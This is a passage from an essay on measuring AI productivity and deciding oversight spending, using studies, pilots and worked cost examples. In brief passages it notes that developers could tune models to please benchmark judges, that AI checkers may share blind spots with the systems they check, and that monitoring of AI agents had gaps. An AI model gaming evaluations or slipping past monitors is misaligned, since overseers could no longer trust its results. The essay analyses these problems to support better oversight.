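Supporters of the rankings argue that people have to use a new tool a lot before they learn what it can do. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who disliked Amazon's ranking but thought most people would not change how they work without an incentive. According to The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia went further and said everyone should be maximising their tokens.

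Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. But the best engineer may use more tokens because he has more good ideas to try, and an average engineer with the same budget might achieve far less.

Some supporters of heavy AI use also profit from it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants staff to use tokens at rates in line with their salaries, and Nvidia's chips process about 80% of those tokens. Nearly half of Amazon's profits in a recent quarter came from the increased value of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

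The argument about learning is still reasonable for the first few months, when the main obstacle is that many people have never tried the tool. It supports counting people, as Amazon's 80% target did, much more than counting tokens, because people learn a lot from their first few tasks with an agent but nothing from leaving a needless task running overnight. A company could ask each person to complete one real task with AI and write down what went wrong, then stop counting use once most people had done so.

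### When people feel faster than they are

Staff can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them, though asking them seems better than counting tokens. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such estimates in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

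Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% range of 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Fixing the tasks in advance was an important part of the design. Some earlier field studies found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they counted things like lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which AI can raise by writing longer code that does the same job.

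The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, and its finding of a slowdown is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI (range 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were 4% faster (range 15% faster to 9% slower).

These figures probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the five that AI speeds up, the experiment will show a saving of only 14%.

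In a later survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded.

Measures of how much AI speeds up work and how much value it adds can differ and both be right. If an analyst uses AI to finish a normal 40-hour week's work in 20 hours, then spends the other 20 building charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand, the analyst has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, which is three times the speed. If each hour of chart work done by hand would have been worth a quarter as much as an hour of the normal work, the total value has risen from the equivalent of 40 normal hours to 60, or 1.5 times.

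Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

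Records of AI use can also overstate how much AI speeds up work. In a study of coding-agent sessions by seven of its staff, METR (2026) warns that such records leave out the work people do without AI. If an agent cuts 20 hours of a 40-hour week to four, those tasks are done five times faster, but the whole week's work is done only about 1.7 times faster, in 24 hours.

More recent evidence suggests large gains in at least one field, AI research itself. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

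AI can be worth buying if it doubles the value of a researcher's work, but not if it raises that value only 1.4 times. Suppose the work is worth $4,000 a day without AI, and AI costs $2,400 a day. At 1.4 times the value, AI adds $1,600 a day, which is less than it costs. At twice the value, it adds $4,000 and is a good purchase. A manager who used the speed figure of three times would expect it to add $8,000.

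### Measuring finished work

The $2,400 figure comes from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It is what the median researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used per day in October 2026 at list prices. One in ten researchers used at least $23,000 a day.

OpenAI also measures how often its agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

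This is a much better measure than tokens because it counts finished tasks from the company's own work. But the overall figure could rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose staff give agents only the two types of work above, with success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other type. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 60%, the overall rate rises from 30% to 57%. OpenAI has warned that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A company that tracks such a figure should keep the mix of tasks fixed or report each type separately.

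The method leaves other ways to inflate the result if a manager's bonus depends on it. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and the figures left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents complete 46 of 100 tasks and the judge marks 20 of the failures as uncertain, the success rate rises from 46% to 58% (46/80). Staff could also overestimate how long a task would take a person, which would move easy tasks into a harder group.

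Human help can also inflate the figure. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention. Work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. An auditor could check a random sample of tasks a month after they were counted as completed to see whether anyone had to redo them.

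AI agents can perform much worse on a company's own work than on standard tests. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on standard tests give task lengths 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because the tests use the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A buyer should therefore try an agent on a sample of its own tasks before relying on a published score.

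*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the customer's view of work that a company would otherwise outsource. It contains 240 freelance projects, including architecture, game development and data analysis, each with the original brief, the files the freelancer worked from, and the freelancer's finished work. An agent gets the same brief and files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

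The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for its new model.

An agent that scores 41.3% may save a buyer less than 41.3% of its costs. Its successes may be concentrated in cheaper projects. In 2025, the leading agent completed 2.5% of projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total price. The buyer also pays for the agent's failures. Suppose every project costs $200 from a freelancer, or $10 from an agent plus $20 to check the result. If the buyer tries the agent first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, the average cost is 10 + 20 + 0.587 × 200 ≈ $147, a saving of 26%.

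AI companies could also distort the index by training their models mainly to score well on it. Judges took 11 minutes on average to assess work that had typically taken a professional more than 11 hours. A developer could therefore gain more from polishing what a judge sees than from fixing a fault that a client would find months later. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that nobody can train a model on them, but this doesn't stop developers from learning what judges like.

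The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. A company that bought agents because of their scores could be disappointed by how they do this work.

### A business case with the missing costs

Suppose Lind's company is considering agents for 100 engineers, who write reports, small internal tools and the software that controls the machines. In a pilot, the agents save each engineer four hours a week. Over 46 weeks at £50 an hour, the saving is:

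100 × 4 × 46 × £50 = £920,000

The agents cost £400,000 a year, so the proposal shows a gain of £520,000, and the budget committee is ready to approve it.

The proposal leaves out two costs. Colleagues in other departments spend 5,000 hours a year correcting the agents' work, which costs £250,000, but they record the time as ordinary work on their timesheets. The agents also make the control software slightly more dangerous. The engineers make 2,000 changes to it a year, and using an agent adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that a change will stop a plant, at a cost of £2 million. The expected cost is 2,000 × 1/10,000 × £2 million = £400,000 a year.

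| | Reports and internal tools | Control software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | £600,000 | £320,000 | £920,000 |
| Cost of the agents | −£250,000 | −£150,000 | −£400,000 |
| **Gain in the proposal** | **£350,000** | **£170,000** | **£520,000** |
| Rework by colleagues | −£130,000 | −£120,000 | −£250,000 |
| Expected cost of serious errors | £0 | −£400,000 | −£400,000 |
| **Gain with all costs** | **£220,000** | **−£350,000** | **−£130,000** |

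With all the costs included, the company would lose £130,000 a year by approving the proposal and gain £220,000 by using agents only for reports and internal tools. From the total alone, the committee could not have seen that gain and would have had reason to reject the agents altogether.

Running the pilot for a full year would probably not reveal the problem. The agents would have an 82% chance of causing no serious error in that time, and the accounts would then show a gain of £270,000 even after rework. The control software would break even only if the added risk were below 1 in 80,000 per change. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 240,000 changes without a serious error, or 120 years at the present rate. The company would have to estimate the risk in other ways, such as by planting faults.

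Agents could also reduce risk. Human engineers make serious errors too, and an agent might make fewer, just as Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company therefore needs to estimate the error rate with and without agents.

The value of the time saved is also uncertain. The table uses a value of £50 for every hour an engineer saves. If half of those hours go into work worth £20 an hour, the average falls to £35, and the gain from using agents for reports and tools drops from £220,000 to £40,000.

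A better pilot could supply most of the missing figures.

1. List the tasks, and define what counts as finished, before deciding who may use the agents. This prevents anyone from raising the count by splitting tasks.
2. Choose at random which engineers get agents. If the company randomises individual tasks instead, engineers may hold some back, as METR's developers did. Randomising people requires a larger pilot, and the company should record who refuses to take part.
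3. Record the hours of everyone who works on a task, including colleagues who correct it over the next three months.
4. Ask managers what the finished work is worth without telling them which engineers had agents.
5. Report routine work and work that could cause serious harm separately.

### Gains across the economy

Some executives may hope that national statistics will settle whether AI is worth the money. Economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Much of the spending goes on imports, which limits its effect on GDP.

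These gains come from spending on AI and from higher share prices, not from using AI to do more work. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if its customers use it to run needless tasks for a leaderboard. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

This is compatible with large gains in some jobs. If AI made work 50% more valuable in occupations that produce 2% of the economy's output, total output would rise by 1%. Spread over three years, that would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity.

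## Deciding what to spend on overseeing AI systems

A company that uses AI has to decide how much to spend on overseeing it. The cost of testing, monitoring, human review and auditing appears in the accounts every month. The main benefit, averted harm, doesn't appear there, so companies tend to favour other spending over oversight.

### Two proposals for the same money

Suppose Lind's company has £300,000 left in its budget. One manager wants more AI agents for writing reports, and has a pilot showing that they would save £400,000 of engineers' time. Another wants to hire four reviewers to check the changes that agents make to the software controlling the machines. A year later, the first manager can use timesheets to show the time saved. The second can show that there were no accidents, but this is weak evidence that the four salaries and the delays to software changes were worthwhile, because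 the company would probably have had no accidents anyway.

Good reviewers can even make their own department look worse. If they find 40 faults that AI agents introduced, the company has 40 more faults on record than a competitor that didn't look for any.

### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this problem will grow as AI improves. Their model gives each task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it is what a firm pays for a person to establish whether the result is right:

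cost to verify = wage × time until errors show ÷ the checker's experience

A programmer learns within milliseconds that code doesn't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn that a start-up was a bad bet. Long waits are expensive because someone remains responsible for the undiscovered error. In the model, a firm uses an AI agent when it costs less than a worker, and checks the agent's work when checking costs less than the firm is willing to pay.

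Suppose there are 100 tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest. A worker costs £100 per task, an agent costs £2 times the task's number, and checking the agent's work costs £1 times the number. The company will pay up to £60 for a check. Agents then take over roughly the first 50 tasks, and the company checks them all. If cheaper computing cuts the agents' price to £1.25 times the number, they take over the first 80, but the company still checks only the first 60, leaving 20 unchecked. If checkers also lose a quarter of their experience, checks become a third more expensive, so the company checks only the first 45 and leaves 35 unchecked.

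Catalini and colleagues expect experience to decline because people learn to judge work by doing it, and firms are automating the junior jobs in which they learn. The paper cites research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Senior staff may speed up the process, because their corrections become training data for the systems that replace them.

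### Who pays when nobody checks

A firm may skip a check even when the check would save society more than it costs. Suppose a contractor's agent saves £900 on each job but has a 1% chance of a fault that causes £100,000 of damage. The contractor would pay for a tenth of the damage, and customers and bystanders would bear the rest. A check costs £300 and prevents 80% of the expected damage.

| | Contractor's gain per job | Gain to everyone, including the contractor |
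|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 900 − 100 = £800 | 900 − 1,000 = −£100 |
| Checked | 900 − 300 − 20 = £580 | 900 − 300 − 200 = £400 |

The contractor is better off without the check, although unchecked jobs do more harm than good overall. The check saves the contractor money only if the contractor bears more than 37.5% of the damage, because 0.375 × £800 = £300. This is why Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for more of the harm they cause.

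They also propose limiting agent work to what a firm can check. In their model, harmful output is the total amount of work multiplied by the share that departs from what people wanted and the share that nobody checks. If those shares are 4% and 25%, a million tasks include 10,000 harmful ones that nobody checked. A firm that will tolerate only 5,000 has to halve the number of tasks or check more of them.

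### How far to trust the model

The model is theoretical and takes wages, the budget for checks and the growth of computing power as given.

Economists commonly argue that firms ignore harm to others. The argument is most convincing where the victims can't sue or the damage exceeds what the firm owns, and weaker where the firm would lose its customers after one serious failure.

The assumption that checks stay expensive is less certain. Some results are much easier to check than to produce, and AI can help people check others. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring tools would lower the cost, but warn against using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its tasks wrong. A checker that misses 10% of those errors leaves 0.5% of tasks wrong. If the checker was trained on the same data and misses 60% of the errors, 3% of tasks remain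 wrong, and the company may still believe the figure is 0.5%. It can estimate the true figure by having people recheck a random sample.

The model also penalises unchecked work too heavily. Companies have never checked everything their human staff do, and a random sample is often enough to show that routine work is good. But a sample is little help with very rare, very damaging errors, where the model's warning matters most.

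In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini cites the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, as an example of hidden risk causing harm. The crash shows that automated systems can fail in ways their operators don't understand, but a company can't use it to work out how large its own risk is.

### A break-even sum

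A company can work out how much good oversight would have to do, even if it can't observe the benefit. Suppose oversight costs $2 million a year and is meant to prevent an accident that would cost $400 million. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly risk by:

2/400 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

If oversight cut the risk of an accident from 1% a year to 0.5%, a company would have a 95% chance of going ten years without an accident, compared with 90% without oversight. No company's accident record could confirm such a small change. Detecting it reliably would take about 4,700 company-years of records with oversight and as many without.

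The company can instead estimate two simpler figures and multiply them. One is the risk of an accident without oversight, which it might estimate from incidents at similar firms or from how often each step towards an accident occurs. The other is the share of accidents that oversight would prevent, for which planted faults can provide some evidence.

| Yearly risk without oversight | Share of accidents prevented | Risk removed, in percentage points | Net gain per year |
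|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 1.2 | $2.8 million |
| 2% | 30% | 0.6 | $0.4 million |
| 1% | 60% | 0.6 | $0.4 million |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3 | −$0.8 million |
| 0.4% | 100% | 0.4 | −$0.4 million |

If the risk is below 0.5%, even perfect oversight costs more than it saves. The committee should therefore spend most of its effort on the first column, which is usually harder to estimate. It should also ask who would bear the loss. If the company would pay only $100 million of the $400 million, oversight must cut the risk by 2 percentage points for the company to break even, so it may reject oversight that is worth having for everyone else.

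Oversight can save more than it costs even if the AI system it oversees still loses money. In the earlier business case, agents working on control software gained Lind's company £50,000 a year before counting serious errors, which had an expected cost of £400,000 a year. A review that cost £60,000 a year and prevented 80% of those errors would save £320,000. Even with the review, the company would lose £90,000 a year, so it would do better not to use the agents on control software.

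### When the harm is common enough to count

Sometimes researchers can measure what happens when people do less of the checking. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Interim results from 2023 showed that this approach cut their reading workload by 44% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

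The danger was that radiologists would miss more cancers, so the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one method or the other and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
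| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was acceptably safe, not whether it was better. They had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the top of the range fell just inside that limit. Per million women screened, the range is from about 620 fewer interval cancers to about 320 more. Whether 320 more would be acceptable is a value judgement.

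The higher detection rate was statistically significant, but it is a less direct measure of averted harm. Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it, while there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 compared with 93). Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused trouble. The detection rate for invasive cancers was also higher with AI, so harmless cancers are less likely to explain the whole increase.

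An outside radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) noted that the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and did not assess cost-effectiveness. The trial also removed some second readings and gave radiologists AI support at the same time, so it can't show what the second reader alone contributes.

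The trial is still far better evidence than most oversight budgets are based on. Researchers could run it because interval cancers affect more than one woman in 1,000, appear within two years and leave medical records. A hospital group that wants to reduce human review of another AI system could copy the design if that system's errors are as common and as easy to trace.

### Counting flaws instead of attacks

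Organisations that can't measure averted harm often report how much work their safeguards did. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to powerful AI models to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to each program's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals, which were as follows on 2 November.

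| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The first number is about 60 times the last. Human review is the bottleneck, as Catalini's model would predict, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed. It also calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to impact than the number of confirmed flaws, though a slow one.

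VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this counts only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. It adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products in the article giving the 217 figure. The larger figure is probably the better count of patches, but it doesn't show how many users have installed them.

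VulnCheck's other criticisms are harder to dismiss. The 94.2% of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and the firms had reviewed only 17% of all findings. Of 34 reports from Anthropic, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19, judged six to be real but minor, and had yet to decide on nine. Each false report takes up a maintainer's time, which Anthropic's totals don't count.

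Attackers have exploited few of the flaws found with AI. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, attackers had exploited 14 of all 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for flaws in general.

A rough estimate of averted harm would start from the number of flaws patched. If attackers would have exploited 1.4% of the 629 patched flaws, the patches prevented the exploitation of about nine. Starting from the 37,966 possible flaws would inflate the estimate to about 530. Preventing even nine could be a large benefit if one was in software that banks or hospitals depend on.

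The 1.4% exploitation rate is also uncertain. Maintainers were already fixing flaws, and more might have been exploited without their work. A low rate therefore doesn't show that the search was useless, just as a year without accidents doesn't show that boiler inspections are useless. But other people might have found and fixed some of the same flaws, as the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger suggest.

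A small percentage can also hide a growing problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Google suggested that most of the increase came from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, possibly by using AI to study the patches. Publishing a fix may therefore increase the danger for users who don't install it.

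### What a delay in training is worth

The length of a delay can mislead in the same way as a count of flaws. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

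A wait can also postpone the danger by more or less than its own length. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such a wait with the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted for itself, postponed it by 37 days. In both cases the postponement was longer than the wait, probably because the wait applies to every new frontier model. The training delay happened only once, so these results don't necessarily apply to it.

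The figures for the waiting period come from a model of events that haven't happened, so nobody can yet check them against results. But it is right to ask how much later the danger arrives, because a six-week wait at a company may not postpone the danger by six weeks.

The length of the delay also does not measure what Anthropic did with the time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work, began moving more than 100 other staff, and dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If this work made the next model safer, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. But the number of vulnerabilities is another measure of activity, and does not show how much safer the company became.

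Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. It still argues that something moved, since the company mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An outside auditor with access to the schedule could settle the question.

### Auditors and their incentives

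*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information should check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. It defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 gives auditors more access and covers the company as a whole, and the paper recommends it as the next goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

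Outside access can reveal problems that a company has missed or not disclosed. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents.

An auditor's opinion is meant to measure whether a company is safe, but a favourable opinion becomes the target once customers or regulators demand one. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become box-ticking exercises and that companies might shop for lenient auditors. Suppose each auditor has a 60% chance of noticing a serious weakness. A company that must accept the first opinion has a 40% chance of passing despite the weakness. If it can consult three auditors privately and publish the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%, assuming their judgements are independent.

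The paper's remedies include standard contracts that prevent such shopping, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people can move between an auditor and a company it has audited. Auditors should choose their own tests instead of confirming that the company passed tests it had selected. Their conclusions should also expire when the system changes, because a new model can make last month's audit misleading. Brundage and colleagues also want a separate body to audit the auditors. These measures would make it harder for companies to buy bad audits, though they wouldn't guarantee good ones.

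*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Hiring an auditor is easy to confirm, so observers may treat it as success before anyone knows what the auditor can see or publish.

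### Duties to report incidents

Incident reports can show what went wrong between audits. Amodei has proposed a law that would require AI companies to report serious incidents publicly, much as Waymo already has to report its crashes to the federal regulator. Catalini and colleagues favour standard incident reports partly because insurers can't price a risk without records of past failures. Such records would also help with the first column of the break-even table.

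Regulators would have to compare the number of reported incidents with the amount of AI use. If a company reports 12 incidents in four million agent tasks one year and 18 in nine million the next, the count has risen by half but the rate has fallen from three per million to two. The rate may also fall because staff stop reporting incidents, so auditors should check a sample of the company's logs against its reports. Regulators should also penalise companies more for hiding an incident than for having one.

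### When an unprovable benefit can justify anything

One serious objection to oversight spending is that if nobody can observe the benefit, a safety department can justify any budget by assuming a large enough disaster. Cutting the yearly risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a million is worth $10 million, while cutting it by one in a thousand is worth $10 billion. Nobody could tell from accident records which figure is right. The people who choose the figure may also benefit from it, as software vendors did before the year 2000.

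Oversight rules can also protect large companies from competition. A $2 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. An established company might support strict rules both because it fears accidents and because the rules would burden its smaller rivals. Those motives are a good reason to check its estimates of the risk, but they don't settle whether the rules are worth having.

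The same lack of evidence weakens the case for spending nothing. By the rule of three, it would take about 600 accident-free company-years to show that the yearly risk is below 0.5%. Few kinds of AI system have a record close to that long, and the systems change so quickly that older years may not count. A committee therefore has to rely on estimates whether or not it decides to spend, but it can make them harder to abuse.

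1. Ask for the risk without oversight and the share of accidents prevented as separate figures, each with a range. Someone outside the oversight department should review both.
2. Judge each addition to the budget separately. Suppose the yearly risk of a $400 million accident is 2%. If the first $1 million prevents 40% of accidents, it is worth $3.2 million. If the second prevents another 20%, it is worth $1.6 million. If the third prevents only 5% more, it is worth $0.4 million, and the company should stop at two.
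3. Compare oversight with other ways of reducing the same risk, including using the AI system for less.
4. Agree in advance on a result that would lead to a cut. For example, the company could end a review that catches no more planted faults than a cheaper automatic check.
5. Give the budget an end date, so that the department has to present new evidence to renew it.
6. If the oversight is a legal duty, base it on how dangerous the system is, and consider paying for small companies' audits from public funds. A small company with a dangerous system would still need an audit, but the cost would be less likely to drive it out of the market.
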